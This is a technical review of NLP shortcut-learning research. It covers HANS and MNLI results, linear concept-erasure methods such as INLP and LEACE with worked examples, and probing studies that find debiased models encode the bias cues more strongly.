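Tu and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the version with the best MNLI score. This partly explains why their BERT-base scored 62.5 percent on HANS, while McCoy and colleagues' scored 53.8 percent. BERT-base's MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three epochs, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth, so stopping as soon as MNLI accuracy levels off misses most of the HANS improvement.

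*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) compared models after one and six epochs on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. The table gives the paper's median accuracies over six runs and adds the average of the two labels.

| Model | Epochs | Entailments | Non-entailments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% | 50% |
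| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 53% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1% | 27.6% | 59% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6% | 68.0% | 75% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4% | 9.7% | 55% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0% | 76.8% | 87% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% | 91% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 96% |

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the heuristic by subtracting accuracy on non-entailments from accuracy on entailments. BERT-base's reliance fell from 93.7 to 18.5 points, but mostly because the model answered "non-entailment" more often. Its accuracy rose 40 points on non-entailments and fell 35 on entailments. RoBERTa-base did improve at the task, gaining 67 points on non-entailments and losing only 1.4 on entailments. BERT-base did better in Tu and colleagues' study, averaging 75.8 percent on this part of HANS, perhaps because they trained it for longer.

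Bandel and colleagues trace the advantage of size to pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the large models predicted words better than the base models did, with perplexity 4 to 8 percent lower on common kinds of sentences and 15 to 33 percent lower on unusual ones. Bandel and colleagues recommend using large, fully trained models as baselines for debiasing methods, since otherwise a method may get credit for improvements that more training would have achieved.

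Size alone does not ensure a good HANS score for language models that answer from a prompt, without MNLI training. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), the 530-billion-parameter model scored 51.6 percent with no worked examples in the prompt, then 60.0 and 73.2 percent as its developers added examples. Madaan and colleagues found that Llama and Mistral models also did poorly without examples and much better with even one. Small recent models can still fail even with examples. Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3 percent with them in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), and strengthening the parts of the network that handle certain long-distance grammatical links raised this only to 54.9 percent.

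### The role of rare counterexamples

Tu and colleagues argue that pretrained models improve on HANS by learning from the few MNLI pairs that contradict the lexical-overlap heuristic. They counted 727 such pairs, non-entailments whose hypothesis words all occur in the premise. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably because the two studies matched words differently. Either count is less than 0.2 percent of the training set.

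To test the idea, Tu and colleagues ranked MNLI's non-entailments by overlap and removed more and more of the highest-ranked ones. HANS accuracy fell for every model. With 6.4 percent of the training data removed, most pretrained models scored near chance, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause a similar drop. Because 6.4 percent is far more than the 727 pairs with complete overlap, the models must also learn from non-entailments with high but incomplete overlap.

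The explanation also fits the effect of longer training. The training loss on high-overlap non-entailments took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, much longer than the average loss did.

This explanation fits the differences between heuristics less closely. About 85 percent of the 727 pairs belong to the lexical-overlap category, where BERT-base was most accurate, at 75.8 percent. It scored 59.1 percent on constituent pairs and 52.7 percent on subsequence pairs. Adding SNLI and two paraphrase datasets to the MNLI training data raised the lexical-overlap score to 89.5 percent but the subsequence score only to 53.1 percent. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps models generalise from rare patterns, but not to patterns missing from the training data.

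HEX adds no counterexamples. In batches of 32, one of the 727 pairs would appear about once every 17 batches, so a HEX model would have few chances to learn what to do when overlap is misleading. A bag-of-words model can help more when it is used to select training examples. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) fine-tuned BERT a second time on examples that a bag-of-words model had either failed to learn or learned and then forgotten. HANS accuracy rose by about eight points to 70.5 percent, while MNLI accuracy fell slightly. HEX's failure on BERT is therefore not good evidence that bag-of-words models are poor detectors of bias.

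Larger models and longer training do not fix every overlap shortcut. Tu and colleagues also trained models to recognise paraphrased questions and tested them on PAWS, which contains pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings. All four pretrained models scored between 36 and 43 percent. The training data contained 247 counterexamples, but the models may need many more because PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS.

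### Missing knowledge or a misplaced boundary

Delbari and Pilehvar argue that a low HANS score comes from the classifier head drawing the boundary in the wrong place, rather than from the encoder failing to capture the difference between the two labels. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, froze it, and trained a new linear classifier on its vectors for each challenge set, using that set's own labels. As a control, they repeated the training with shuffled labels.

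| Test set | BERT's own head | New linear classifier | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 65.0% | 95.6% | 56.2% |
| Stress test, numerical reasoning | 42.6% | 97.4% | 51.5% |
| Stress test, negation | 56.0% | 80.1% | 47.9% |
| Stress test, word overlap | 59.0% | 80.9% | 48.0% |

BERT's own head classified only 32.4 percent of the HANS non-entailments correctly, but a linear boundary could separate the two labels almost perfectly. Delbari and Pilehvar take this as evidence that the encoder encodes the relevant information and the head does not use it.

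The HANS figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the pairs come from only 30 templates, each with a single label. A classifier trained on HANS can therefore learn which label goes with each template without knowing anything about entailment. The shuffled-label control does not rule this out, because shuffling the labels of individual pairs also breaks the link between template and label. Testing on templates held out of training would be a better check. Still, Delbari and Pilehvar show that separability rises as BERT sees more MNLI data, which suggests that learning the task contributes to it.

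They also point out that separability is not always high. For a BERT model trained on paraphrases, a linear classifier reached only 61.4 percent on PAWS, compared with 57.2 percent with shuffled labels. But PAWS does not come from a small set of templates, so this result fits the template explanation equally well.

The negation and overlap stress tests give better support. Within each test, every pair ends in the same phrase, so a classifier cannot use the phrase to predict the label. A new linear classifier still raised accuracy from below 60 percent to about 80, close to BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs. Much of the fault for these distractions therefore seems to lie in the head. This correction requires labelled examples of the distraction, as Delbari and Pilehvar acknowledge, so it cannot help against a shortcut nobody has noticed.

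Delbari and Pilehvar apply the same idea to variation between training runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) had reported that BERT models with similar MNLI scores differ widely on HANS. In Delbari and Pilehvar's experiments, one run scored 67.6 percent on HANS and another 52.8 percent, but the two had nearly equal linear separability, at 95.5 and 95.0 percent. Delbari and Pilehvar attribute the difference in accuracy to the randomly initialised head.

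*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) complicates this account. It gradually changed the weights of one MNLI model into those of another and measured performance along the way. Performance stayed steady between two models that both relied on overlap, but tended to break down between one of these and a model that generalised well. This suggests that the two kinds of model differ by more than a small shift in the decision boundary. However, the experiment changed the encoder and head together, so it does not show which is responsible for the difference.

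Delbari and Pilehvar also tried to remove the overlap cue from the training data. They grouped MNLI pairs by overlap and kept equal numbers of each label in every group, which left 235,000 pairs. After training on these, BERT's accuracy on HANS non-entailments rose from 32.4 to 48.8 percent, but its accuracy on entailments fell from 97.7 to 79.1 percent and its overall score from 65.0 to 63.9. They conclude that overlap was not the main cause of BERT's failure, since removing it should have improved the score.

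Another possible explanation is that counterexamples are rare. Tu and colleagues counted only 727 non-entailments with complete overlap in MNLI, divided between "neutral" and "contradiction", so a balanced set could contain at most about 360 completely overlapping pairs of each label. Balancing made overlap a less useful cue, and BERT answered "entailment" less often, but balancing added no new examples from which BERT could learn to tell the HANS pairs apart.

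## Erasing a labelled concept from text embeddings

HEX changes how a model trains but does not constrain the vectors that the finished encoder produces. Concept erasure leaves the encoder unchanged and edits those vectors, called embeddings, directly. It starts with a set of embeddings, each labelled with the value of a concept, such as the author's gender or the language of the text. From these it computes a map, usually a fixed projection, and applies it to every embedding before a classifier or search program uses it.

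Erasure uses labels to identify the shortcut, whereas HEX uses a bias-only model. A word list is enough to label hypotheses that contain a negation, but labelling gender or race usually requires annotation, and a separate line of work tries to do without labels. Erasure's advantage over HEX is that the classifier receives edited embeddings in both training and testing, which removes the mismatch that HEX leaves between them.

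### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative null-space projection, or INLP. For a concept with two values it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the embeddings. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Replace each embedding x with x − (w·x / w·w) w. This deletes the component along w and leaves x in the null space of w, the set of vectors to which the classifier responds with zero.
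3. Train a new classifier on the projected embeddings and project again.
4. Stop when no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

Each round removes one dimension, and the rounds combine into a single projection matrix. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors, using 7,500 male-associated words, 7,500 female-associated words and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words fell from 100 to 49.3 percent. The first ten rounds reduced it to 54.4 percent, whereas deleting ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", reduced it only to 80.7 percent.

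Ravfogel and colleagues needed far more rounds to remove gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies, training 300 classifiers. Each biography was labelled with one of 28 professions. Accuracy at predicting the profession fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent, and the typical gap between men and women in true positive rate fell from 18.4 to 9.5 points.

Much of this deletion may be unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated the word-vector experiment with a single projection that removes the difference between the concept's two mean vectors. This projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

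### LEACE and the condition for linear erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one projection can be enough. No linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess if, and only if, the embeddings have the same mean for every value of the concept. An equivalent condition is that every coordinate of the embedding X has zero covariance with the concept label Z:

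Cov(X, Z) = 0.

A linear classifier's average score for a group is its score at the group's mean. With a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers, the group's average loss cannot be lower than the loss at its average score. So if all groups have the same mean, the classifier cannot achieve a lower average loss than one that gives every embedding the same score. This result applies to loss, not necessarily accuracy, and is exact only on the data used to compute the map.

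Many maps satisfy the condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the embeddings least, in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean embedding, W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Q projects onto the directions in which the whitened embeddings covary with the concept. The map thus whitens an embedding, isolates the part associated with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. When the concept has two values, the covariance is a single vector d, and the formula becomes

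r(x) = x − d · (dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings.

Erasing a concept with k values requires deleting at most k − 1 dimensions. To remove 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, Belrose and colleagues deleted 17 dimensions with LEACE. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

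### Four documents in two dimensions

Suppose a collection contains bills and tweets, each about immigration or taxes. Let s be 1 for a bill and −1 for a tweet, and let t be 1 for immigration and −1 for taxes. The encoder produces the embedding (2s + t, t), so the first coordinate mixes source and topic and the second contains only topic. With one document of each kind, the mean is (0, 0), the covariance with source is d = (2, 0), and

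Σ = [5 1; 1 1].

Putting these into the formula gives r(x) = (x₂, x₂). The table compares this with the other two methods.

| Document | Original | LEACE | Mean difference deleted | INLP, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill, immigration | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Bill, taxes | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Tweet, immigration | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Tweet, taxes | (−3, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−2, −2) |

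In the original embeddings, the nearest neighbour of the immigration bill is the tax bill, but after LEACE it is the immigration tweet. Deleting the mean difference also removes source information, but it discards the topic information in the first coordinate. It changes the embeddings by a mean squared distance of 5, compared with 4 for LEACE.

INLP does worse here. The linear classifier with the widest margin has weights (1, −1) and identifies the source perfectly. But changing the source shifts an embedding along (1, 0), so deleting the component along (1, −1) leaves some information about the source. A new classifier can still get three of the four documents right, so INLP runs a second round, which deletes the only remaining dimension and maps every document to (0, 0). Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so INLP rarely erases all the information in them.

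### Removing source and language from document embeddings

The same problem arises when people search or sort documents from several collections. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) used LEACE to remove information about a document's source or language from the output of ten embedding models. These models often train on batches that each come from a single source, which can leave documents from different sources in different regions of the embedding space.

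Their first group of tests used congressional bill summaries, newspaper articles and executive orders, all labelled with the same 21 policy categories. They grouped the embeddings into 21 clusters and measured purity, the extent to which each cluster holds documents from a single category. The other tests used pairs of documents about the same event or case. These pairs included summaries of US Supreme Court cases from Wikipedia and two legal services, LexisNexis and Oyez, and summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. These tests measured recall, the share of documents whose nearest neighbour is the matching document.

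The table shows results for a multilingual model, E5-base, and an English one, GIST-large. Each cell gives the score before and after erasure.

| Documents | Measure | E5-base | GIST-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills, newspapers | Purity | 24.0% / 37.5% | 36.1% / 49.2% |
| Orders, newspapers | Purity | 25.2% / 29.7% | 37.5% / 47.1% |
| All three sources | Purity | 21.2% / 34.6% | 29.4% / 43.4% |
| LexisNexis, Wikipedia | Recall | 18.8% / 34.1% | 30.5% / 41.4% |
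| LexisNexis, Oyez | Recall | 57.5% / 75.8% | 78.7% / 83.4% |
| Oyez, Wikipedia | Recall | 37.1% / 73.7% | 76.0% / 82.6% |
| German, Italian | Recall | 12.4% / 74.9% | 1.4% / 9.0% |
| German, French | Recall | 17.8% / 74.8% | 3.9% / 15.2% |
| French, Italian | Recall | 82.1% / 97.9% | 14.4% / 55.1% |

All ten models improved in all nine settings, though sometimes by very little. The largest gains came from multilingual models on German paired with French or Italian. E5-base had evidently learned to represent the content of a German and an Italian summary in similar ways, but before erasure the distances between embeddings depended mostly on language. GIST-large gained much less on these pairs, presumably because it had learned less about what the two texts have in common, and erasure can only uncover information that the embeddings already contain.

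Erasure helped most when the unwanted concept accounted for much of the variation in the embeddings. For the German and French summaries, the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, separated the two languages almost exactly. Across models and paired datasets, the share of variance in this component correlated at 0.79 with the percentage improvement in recall. This correlation may be partly arithmetic, because a dominant language direction also lowers the starting recall, and the same absolute gain is a larger percentage of a lower number.

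Fan and colleagues also checked whether erasure makes embeddings worse for other tasks. They fitted one map on the bills and newspapers and another on the LexisNexis and Wikipedia summaries, then tested both on standard retrieval and similarity benchmarks, where average scores did not fall. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since a map for two sources removes only one of hundreds of dimensions. Deleting principal components instead gave less consistent gains on the main tasks and did much worse on the benchmarks.

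The method failed on English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a few articles each. An earlier study that used LEACE for multilingual search found mixed results, perhaps because it matched short queries to documents instead of documents to each other. The theory assumes that source and content are uncorrelated, and it does not establish whether removing one unwanted influence strengthens or weakens the others. Fan and colleagues measured the effect of erasure on the task but not on untargeted cues.

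### What non-linear classifiers still recover

Clustering and nearest-neighbour search depend on distances, so removing a dominant direction immediately changes their results. A classifier with hidden layers can also use patterns that no linear classifier detects. After INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to chance on the word vectors, a network with one hidden layer still identified gender 85.0 percent of the time.

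LEACE has the same limitation. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained small neural networks to recover the erased concept from three datasets.

| Embeddings and concept | Guessing | Before erasure | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, gender | 50.0% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Biographies (BERT), gender | 53.5% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Tweets, race | 50.0% | 88.0% | 84.5% |

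LEACE equalises only the group means, so the groups can still differ in spread or shape. Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, searches for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match. It measures the mismatch by comparing the similarity of embeddings within groups with their similarity across groups, and adjusts the projection to reduce the difference. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. LEOPARD generally worked better when LEACE was applied first.

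Stronger erasure greatly reduced profession accuracy on the biographies. Before erasure, a classifier predicted the profession with 80.0 percent accuracy. When LEOPARD kept 350 of BERT's 768 dimensions, profession accuracy was 72.7 percent and a network could still recover gender 67.4 percent of the time. Keeping 150 dimensions lowered these figures to 65.5 and 55.9 percent. Although race and sentiment were uncorrelated in the tweets, LEOPARD had to cut 300 dimensions to 15 to bring race recovery down to 57.2 percent, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8 to 70.2 percent. Two earlier methods with non-linear maps both reduced race recovery to 53.7 percent while keeping sentiment accuracy at 73.9 percent, so part of LEOPARD's loss of accuracy on the tweets comes from relying on a projection.

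*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) edits each embedding separately. It trains a neural network to predict the concept and uses its gradient to find the change that would make the concept harder to detect. It keeps only the part of that change that follows directions in which nearby embeddings of real text vary, and limits the size of the step. These restrictions are meant to keep the edited embedding similar to those of real text, because an embedding unlike them is more likely to have lost other information. A fuller version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then a second projection that reduces differences in covariance between the groups.

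They tested it on 13 language models and three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Each concept had a control task, such as predicting the profession when erasing gender. The table shows how far above chance a new network's accuracy on the concept stayed when the method could lower control accuracy by at most one or five points. The brackets show how many of the settings within that limit were at chance.

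| Method | Loss of at most 1 point | Loss of at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (5 of 38) | 18.6 (5 of 39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (7 of 38) | 13.7 (8 of 39) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (13 of 39) | 4.0 (13 of 39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (19 of 33) | 0.0 (34 of 38) |

Obliviator, the method by Akbari and colleagues, reduces a statistical measure of dependence. MANCE++ clearly did better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because the paper elsewhere counts only 13 settings in which Obliviator stayed within the limits. Gender was the hardest concept to erase because it correlates with profession. MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 3 of the 13 models with a loss of at most one point, and in 12 with a loss of at most five points.

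These scores depend on the kind of classifier used to detect the concept. Avitan and colleagues used a neural network with two layers and 128 hidden units, and MANCE itself uses neural networks to determine its edits. In the INLP experiment, the small network recovered gender from the word vectors 85.0 percent of the time, while a support vector machine, also non-linear, scored at chance on the same vectors. Failure by one kind of classifier is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

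### When the concept predicts the label

Erasing a concept that is correlated with the task label, as every shortcut cue is, can also remove evidence for the task. Ravfogel and colleagues measured this on tweets by varying the share of positive tweets written in African American English and giving the negative tweets the opposite mix. The gap is again the difference in true positive rate between the two dialects.

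| Share of positive tweets in African American English | Sentiment accuracy before / after INLP | Gap before / after INLP |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% / 75% | 19 / 16 points |
| 60% | 78% / 74% | 29 / 22 points |
| 70% | 81% / 66% | 38 / 24 points |
| 80% | 84% / 67% | 45 / 15 points |

The classifier scored 76 percent on the balanced data, which is roughly how well it can do without help from dialect. After INLP at an 80 percent share, it scored nine points below that level, so the projection must have removed evidence of sentiment too.

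Kumar and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose some coordinates describe the concept, others describe the task, and the concept coordinates alone predict the concept perfectly. They prove that a probe for the concept will still use the task coordinates if these help separate the examples closest to its boundary, because using them widens the margin. INLP then removes a direction that partly encodes the task. The first projection can also mix the two kinds of coordinates, so that a classifier that had ignored the concept starts to depend on it. Later rounds cannot undo this, and enough of them can reduce every embedding to zero.

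The experiments on MNLI and tweets fit the proof. As the correlation grew stronger, INLP removed more of the task information, until the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. When the initial classifier did not use the concept, INLP either made it use the concept or lowered its accuracy, whatever the strength of the correlation.

LEACE trains no probe, so it avoids this particular error, but correlation still affects it. Return to the bills and tweets, and suppose that three quarters of the bills are about immigration and three quarters of the tweets about taxes. The covariance with source is now (2.5, 0.5) instead of (2, 0), because part of the difference between sources is a difference in topic. LEACE now gives each document two equal coordinates, both t − s/2:

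| Document | Share of its source | Each coordinate after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Bill, immigration | 75% | 0.5 |
| Bill, taxes | 25% | −1.5 |
| Tweet, immigration | 25% | 1.5 |
| Tweet, taxes | 75% | −0.5 |

Bills and tweets both average zero, as the condition requires. But the coordinates of the two common kinds of document differ by 1, down from 2 in the balanced collection, so noise would make their topics easier to confuse. Among documents on the same topic, the coordinate still reveals the source exactly.

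He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that linear methods cannot avoid this conflict when the concept and the task label are associated. Bills and tweets cover different topics, so a score that depends only on topic must have a different average for each source. Erasure requires these averages to be equal, so the embeddings must either lose their linear signal about topic or keep some linear signal about source within at least one topic.

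In the LEACE paper, applying LEACE to BERT embeddings of biographies reduced the gender gap in predicting professions from 19.8 to 8.4 points. The gap rose to 15.8 points when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the erased embeddings. This may be because a linear classifier can exploit gender differences that remain within professions, even though gender has zero covariance with the erased embeddings overall.

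### Preserving task information

He and colleagues propose equalising the mean embeddings of the concept's classes within each task label. In the skewed collection, this gives every immigration document the embedding (2, 1) and every tax document (−2, −1), whatever its source. The embedding still helps predict the source, but only because the topic does. Fitting this version requires labels for both the concept and the task.

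They tested it on images, including chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube. A collapsed lung appeared in 88 percent of the images with a tube and 11 percent of those without. After ordinary LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis. The modified version recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost on the diagnosis, and it left about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as ordinary LEACE did. Nobody has yet shown the same for text.

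In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) keep the usual condition but also require the embeddings' covariance with the task label to stay exactly the same. Their method, SPLICE, makes the smallest change that meets both conditions. They fine-tuned BERT to identify professors' biographies and strengthened the correlation between profession and gender in the training data. On test data without the correlation, SPLICE kept its accuracy better than LEACE did.

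SPLICE's advantage over LEACE disappears if someone trains a new linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Holstege and colleagues prove that all projections that delete the same directions then lead to the same predictions. In the skewed collection, SPLICE multiplies t − s/2 by different constants from LEACE but adds no information. SPLICE still helps when the classifier is regularised or isn't retrained.

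The last case is common with language models. Holstege and colleagues tested whether Llama models continued sentences about a profession with "he" or "she". They gave each profession two scores. The stereotype score is high for professions stereotyped as male, such as "plumber". The stated-gender score is high for words that are male by definition, such as "waiter", and low for words that are female by definition, such as "waitress". In Llama 3 8B before erasure, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98. LEACE reduced this factor to 0.88 and SPLICE to 0.82. The factor for stated gender fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE and to 13.43 with SPLICE. In Llama 2 7B, SPLICE raised the stated-gender factor from 15.71 to 24.27, so it strengthened the legitimate cue instead of just preserving it.

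All these methods assume that an ideal model would not need the concept. Joshi, Pan and He questioned this in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022). Punctuation is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so a model should ignore it, but a model needs negation words to get the answer right. Erasing negation from an NLI encoder would weaken the shortcut of predicting contradiction from negation words, but would also make it harder to distinguish "she is selling the sticks" from "she is not selling the sticks".

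Erasing a concept that a model uses can make its predictions much worse. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting an equal number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

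## Debiased models that encode the bias more strongly

Concept erasure tries to remove a cue from the embeddings. A more common group of methods for natural language inference instead changes what the model learns from each training example. These methods raise accuracy on HANS. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained probes on the finished models and found that, in most cases, the probes recovered the cue more easily after debiasing than after ordinary training. Before this, researchers had largely assumed that the improved models had also learned representations less tied to the cue.

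### Learning less from the easy examples

Like HEX, the methods they tested need a bias-only model. Let p_b be the probability this model assigns to a label, and p_m the probability the main model assigns to it.

Product of experts (PoE) multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales them to sum to one:

p_c = softmax(log p_b + log p_m).

Training minimises −log p_c for the correct label. At test time the main model predicts alone.

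Debiased focal loss (DFL) instead gives each of the N training examples a weight:

−(1/N) Σ (1 − p_b)^γ log p_m,

where both probabilities are for the correct label. A larger γ reduces the influence of examples that the bias-only model gets right. Example reweighting, one of the methods that Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, uses the weight 1 − p_b, which makes it DFL with γ = 1.

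Confidence regularization, which Utama and colleagues proposed in 2020, starts by training an ordinary model as a teacher. It then flattens the teacher's probabilities on examples that the bias-only model finds easy, and trains a new main model to match the flattened values s:

−(1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ sᵢₖ log p_m,ᵢₖ,

where i runs over examples and k over labels. The new model still learns from the easy examples, but with less confidence.

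Suppose there are only two labels, nine in ten pairs with complete word overlap are entailments, and the bias-only model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 whenever it detects such overlap. The main model still gives both labels equal probability. Under PoE, the gradient on its score for the correct label has size 0.1 for each entailment and 0.9 for each non-entailment. Over ten such pairs, the gradients from the nine entailments and the one non-entailment cancel out, so the main model does not lower its loss by linking overlap to entailment.

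DFL with γ = 1 gives the same balance. With γ = 2, the weights are 0.01 and 0.81, so the single non-entailment counts nine times as much as all nine entailments together. The main model can now lower its loss by learning the opposite shortcut, which requires detecting overlap.

Unlike HEX, these three methods do not project anything out, and their losses have no term for the information in the encoder's vectors. The encoder can therefore keep the cue or even represent it more clearly.

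### Measuring how easily a probe finds the cue

Mendelson and Belinkov defined three probing tasks, each based on a yes-or-no property of a sentence pair. The negation task is to detect whether the hypothesis contains any of 27 negative words, such as "no", "never" and words ending in "n't". The overlap task is to detect whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise, and the subsequence task is to detect whether they form an unbroken run there. Too few MNLI pairs fit the constituent heuristic for a fourth task. For each task, they took every pair with the property and an equal number without it, then trained a linear probe on BERT's pooled output.

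Accuracy is a blunt measure for such a probe, because a probe with enough training data can do well even on vectors that represent the property poorly. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also used description-length probing, a method by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov that rewards a probe for learning from few examples. It treats the labels as a message to someone who already has the vectors:

1. The sender transmits the labels of the first 2 percent of the examples at one bit each, the cost of a yes-or-no answer without any prediction.
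2. Sender and receiver both train the same probe on these examples.
3. The sender transmits the next block of labels using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing.
4. Both retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and repeat until they reach the end of the data.

Compression is the number of bits needed to encode the labels at one bit each, divided by the total number of bits this procedure uses. The MNLI overlap task has 18,542 training pairs, so its labels take 18,542 bits without a probe. They take about 5,800 bits at a compression of 3.2 and about 3,800 at 4.9.

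### Compression and HANS accuracy on MNLI

Mendelson and Belinkov combined the losses with several bias-only models. One received hand-made features such as the share of common words. Another was TinyBERT, which has 4.4 million parameters to BERT-base's 110 million and so tends to learn only simple patterns. A third was a full-sized BERT trained on just 2,000 examples. Some stayed frozen while the main model trained, and others trained jointly with it. The table gives means and standard deviations over five random seeds. HANS accuracy covers only the non-entailment examples in the part of HANS that matches the cue.

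| Method | Bias-only model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 3.2 ± 0.2 | 38.9 ± 18.8% | 3.2 ± 0.3 | 6.5 ± 3.0% |
| PoE | Features, joint | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 65.3 ± 4.8% | 4.2 ± 0.5 | 17.4 ± 1.8% |
| PoE | TinyBERT, frozen | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 63.5 ± 5.5% | 3.9 ± 0.5 | 13.2 ± 4.2% |
| PoE | TinyBERT, joint | 4.2 ± 0.1 | 73.1 ± 6.6% | 4.3 ± 0.2 | 27.2 ± 5.2% |
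| DFL | Features, joint | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 67.4 ± 9.7% | 4.4 ± 0.5 | 28.4 ± 6.6% |
| DFL | 2,000 examples, frozen | 4.1 ± 0.1 | 57.1 ± 13.0% | 3.9 ± 0.2 | 38.4 ± 16.4% |
| DFL | TinyBERT, frozen | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 75.3 ± 4.8% | 4.6 ± 0.4 | 45.9 ± 6.9% |
| DFL | TinyBERT, joint | 4.9 ± 0.3 | 74.0 ± 5.8% | 4.7 ± 0.2 | 57.6 ± 9.6% |
| Confidence regularization | 2,000 examples, frozen | 4.6 ± 0.5 | 53.2 ± 14.2% | 4.3 ± 0.4 | 18.4 ± 5.9% |

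Every debiased model did better on HANS than the ordinary model and had higher compression. BERT's compression on the overlap task was 1.4 with random weights and 1.9 after pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning had already raised it further, making the cue easier to find, and debiasing raised it again.

The rise in compression is more certain than some of the gains on HANS. Confidence regularization raised overlap accuracy by 14 points, but this is only about 1.4 times the standard error because the ordinary model's accuracy varied so much between seeds. The method also raised compression from 3.2 to 4.6, which is nearly six times the standard error. Since the HANS figures leave out entailments, part of the gain in accuracy may also come from models answering "non-entailment" more often.

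Overlap usually goes with entailment in MNLI, so a probe might detect overlap from the model's predicted label alone. Mendelson and Belinkov checked this by probing pairs with a single label at a time, and the trends did not change. They also probed for nine general properties, such as verb tense and whether the subject is plural. Average compression rose by at most 0.14 on eight of these and by 0.75 on the ninth, sentence length, where the ordinary model's results varied too much between seeds for a clear comparison. Debiasing seems to have strengthened the encoding of the cues far more than that of linguistic information in general.

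### How closely the two effects go together

The paper's stronger claim is that the more a method debiases a model's predictions, the more strongly the model encodes the cue. The next table gives the correlation between compression and accuracy on test data where the cue is misleading, calculated across debiased models. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset in which claims containing negative words tend to have the label "refutes".

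| Cue and dataset | Compression, ordinary | Compression, debiased | Correlation (models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, SNLI | 3.48 | 4.41 to 5.24 | 0.76 (6) |
| Negation, MNLI | 2.42 | 2.60 to 2.85 | −0.26 (7) |
| Negation, FEVER | 2.97 | 3.00 to 3.31 | 0.29 (7) |
| Overlap, SNLI | 4.6 | 4.1 to 5.8 | 0.75 (7) |
| Overlap, MNLI | 3.2 | 3.6 to 4.9 | 0.36 (8) |
| Subsequence, SNLI | 5.4 | 4.4 to 6.7 | 0.67 (7) |
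| Subsequence, MNLI | 3.2 | 3.9 to 4.7 | 0.63 (8) |

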